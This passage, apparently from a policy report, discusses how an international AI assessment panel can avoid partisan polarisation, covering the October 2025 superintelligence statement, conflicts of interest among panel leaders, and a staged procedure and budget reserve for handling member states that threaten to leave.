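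The panel can fix the problem by adding one sentence saying that companies and other organizations design, train and release these systems. Leaving out that fact does not make the text more neutral. Complaints from opposite sides also don't prove that a body has found the middle, though its leaders may be tempted to think so. The American complaint concerned the UN's authority and Salvaggio's concerned the text, so both, one or neither could be right.

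### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

An appeal signed by people from opposing camps avoids some of these problems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, published a one-sentence call to prohibit developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably.

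The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. Other signers included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. About 800 people had signed when the institute released the statement, and the total later passed 100,000.

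The statement made it harder to present fear of advanced AI as left-wing. The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. An advocacy group paid for that poll, but its results are consistent with the independent surveys in which both parties favour caution.

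The statement Bannon signed did not change what governments do. No government has adopted the prohibition, and Trump still dismissed warnings about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026. Bannon's signature evidently did not sway Trump, whose cues matter much more to Republican voters.

The statement was also easier to sign than a treaty would be. It named no institution to enforce the ban, so signers did not have to agree on whether the UN, Washington or anyone else should do it. Bannon, who has spent years attacking "globalists", might well refuse to support an international inspectorate. Cross-party agreement on a danger helps people trying to found an international body, but they also need agreement on the body itself.

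Opponents can also use an appeal like this against a body that its signatories later join. Bengio signed four months before the General Assembly appointed him to a panel that must not prescribe policy. In a speech at the UN a month before the statement, Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the panel with him, announced a call for international "red lines" on AI. Neither did anything improper, since they were private citizens with relevant knowledge. But an opponent can quote both appeals to argue that the panel's leaders chose their policy before they assessed the evidence. Members of an assessment body should declare earlier appeals when they join, and should not sign new ones on subjects the body assesses until their term ends.

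### The case against excessive neutrality

Rules like these can go too far. A body that avoids every divisive finding may keep its reputation but fail at its task, because the most important findings will usually cost somebody money or embarrass a government. The UN panel points out that policymakers need evidence to act, but that clear evidence may come too late. A body that reported risks only once nobody disputed them would often report them after the harm had happened.

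Caution can also look like bias. The WHO's polite statements about China in January 2020 gave its critics some of their best arguments. The UN panel was accused of being political because of its restrained definition of AI, an accusation that a blunter definition would have avoided.

A body will face some attacks whatever it does. The United States opposed the UN panel before it had published anything, and ordered its own exit from the IPCC without citing any particular report. Softer reports would probably not have prevented either decision. A body that weakens its findings to please such a government becomes less useful and gains nothing.

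The *Nature* study shows that conduct still matters. The evidence supports publishing divisive findings and refusing partisan acts, which is a narrower restriction than silence. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the body publishes | Example | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "The model failed four of ten tests for misuse" | Facts moved both parties the same way or had no effect |
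| Guidance | "Developers should run these tests before release" | The CDC's guidance on masks moved both parties the same way |
| Support for a policy | "Governments should make these tests compulsory" | Climate scientists who did this lost little or no credibility |
| Criticism of a leader | "The president was wrong to repeal the testing rule" | None of these experiments tested it |
| Endorsement of a candidate | "Vote for the candidate who supports testing" | Large losses among opponents and no persuasion |

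Most of this evidence comes from Americans and concerns health or climate, so an AI body should test its own wording before a major release. Staff can also check a draft by swapping in the name of another company or another governing party. If they would then describe the same failure differently, they should reword the sentence but keep the finding.

### A procedure for a partisan split

The survey described earlier gives the best warning. Staff should run it before the body's first major report and repeat it at least once a year in the countries that matter most. These changes suggest that a split is opening:

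- the partisan gap in confidence in the body grows by ten points or more while the gap for the UN stays still (chance alone can produce five or six);
- more people think politics affects the body's work, including people who share its perceived politics;
- "don't know" answers fall quickly in one party only, which suggests that its leaders or media have started to talk about the body;
- politicians from only one side quote its reports;
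- a government asks for recorded votes on routine matters, pays late or stops nominating experts.

The last sign may come before any change in public opinion, so staff should not wait for a poll to confirm it. The ten-point threshold is a judgement, and nobody has tested the following steps together.

| Stage | What the body should do |
|---|---|
| Individual critics attack a report | Reply within a day or two with the evidence. Correct real errors publicly, along with the procedure that allowed them. |
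| One party's leaders take up the criticism | Ask respected people from that party to explain the body's methods. Brief both parties' legislators on the same terms. Make any reform that the complaint justifies. |
| A government withholds money or threatens to leave | Find out what it wants. Negotiate over costs, procedures and the pace of work, and refuse to change findings. Start to look for other funders. |
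| The government leaves | Keep publishing on schedule, keep technical contacts open, and state the terms on which it can return. |

At the second stage, the body's head should not respond to a politician's attacks with personal attacks. A personal quarrel would turn a dispute over evidence into a contest between two people, and most of the politician's supporters already side with the politician. At the third stage, delay helps the body, since most threats to leave do not end in withdrawal.

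An international body needs a reserve to cover lost contributions when a member leaves. Suppose a body has a budget of $10 million a year, one member pays $2 million of that, and the body replaces the money steadily over two years. If the member stops paying on the day it gives notice, the annual shortfall shrinks from $2 million to zero over those two years, and the body loses $2 million in total. If the member pays for a full year of notice, the body has replaced half the money before the payments stop and loses only $500,000. A treaty that requires payment during the notice period would therefore save the body $1.5 million, but the body should still hold the full $2 million because a member may leave without paying what it owes, as the United States did when it left the WHO.

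Experts from the departing country should be able to stay on as individuals if their government lets them. The body should publish its methods and data in a form that a national agency can reuse under its own name. Companies in the departing country can keep cooperating with the body where they need its tests to sell in other markets.

Working with regional governments run by the opposition is riskier. It would keep information coming, but it would also make the body look like the opposition's ally, which might delay the national government's return. If the body offers such cooperation, it should offer the same terms to regions run by the governing party.

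When a powerful state leaves, other states become more likely to follow. The body's leaders should therefore speak to the remaining governments before the news becomes public, and ask several of them, from the left and the right, to confirm their membership on the same day. The members should also decide in advance how a state can come back. A new government will find it easier to rejoin if it can do so by letter and repay its old debts over several years.
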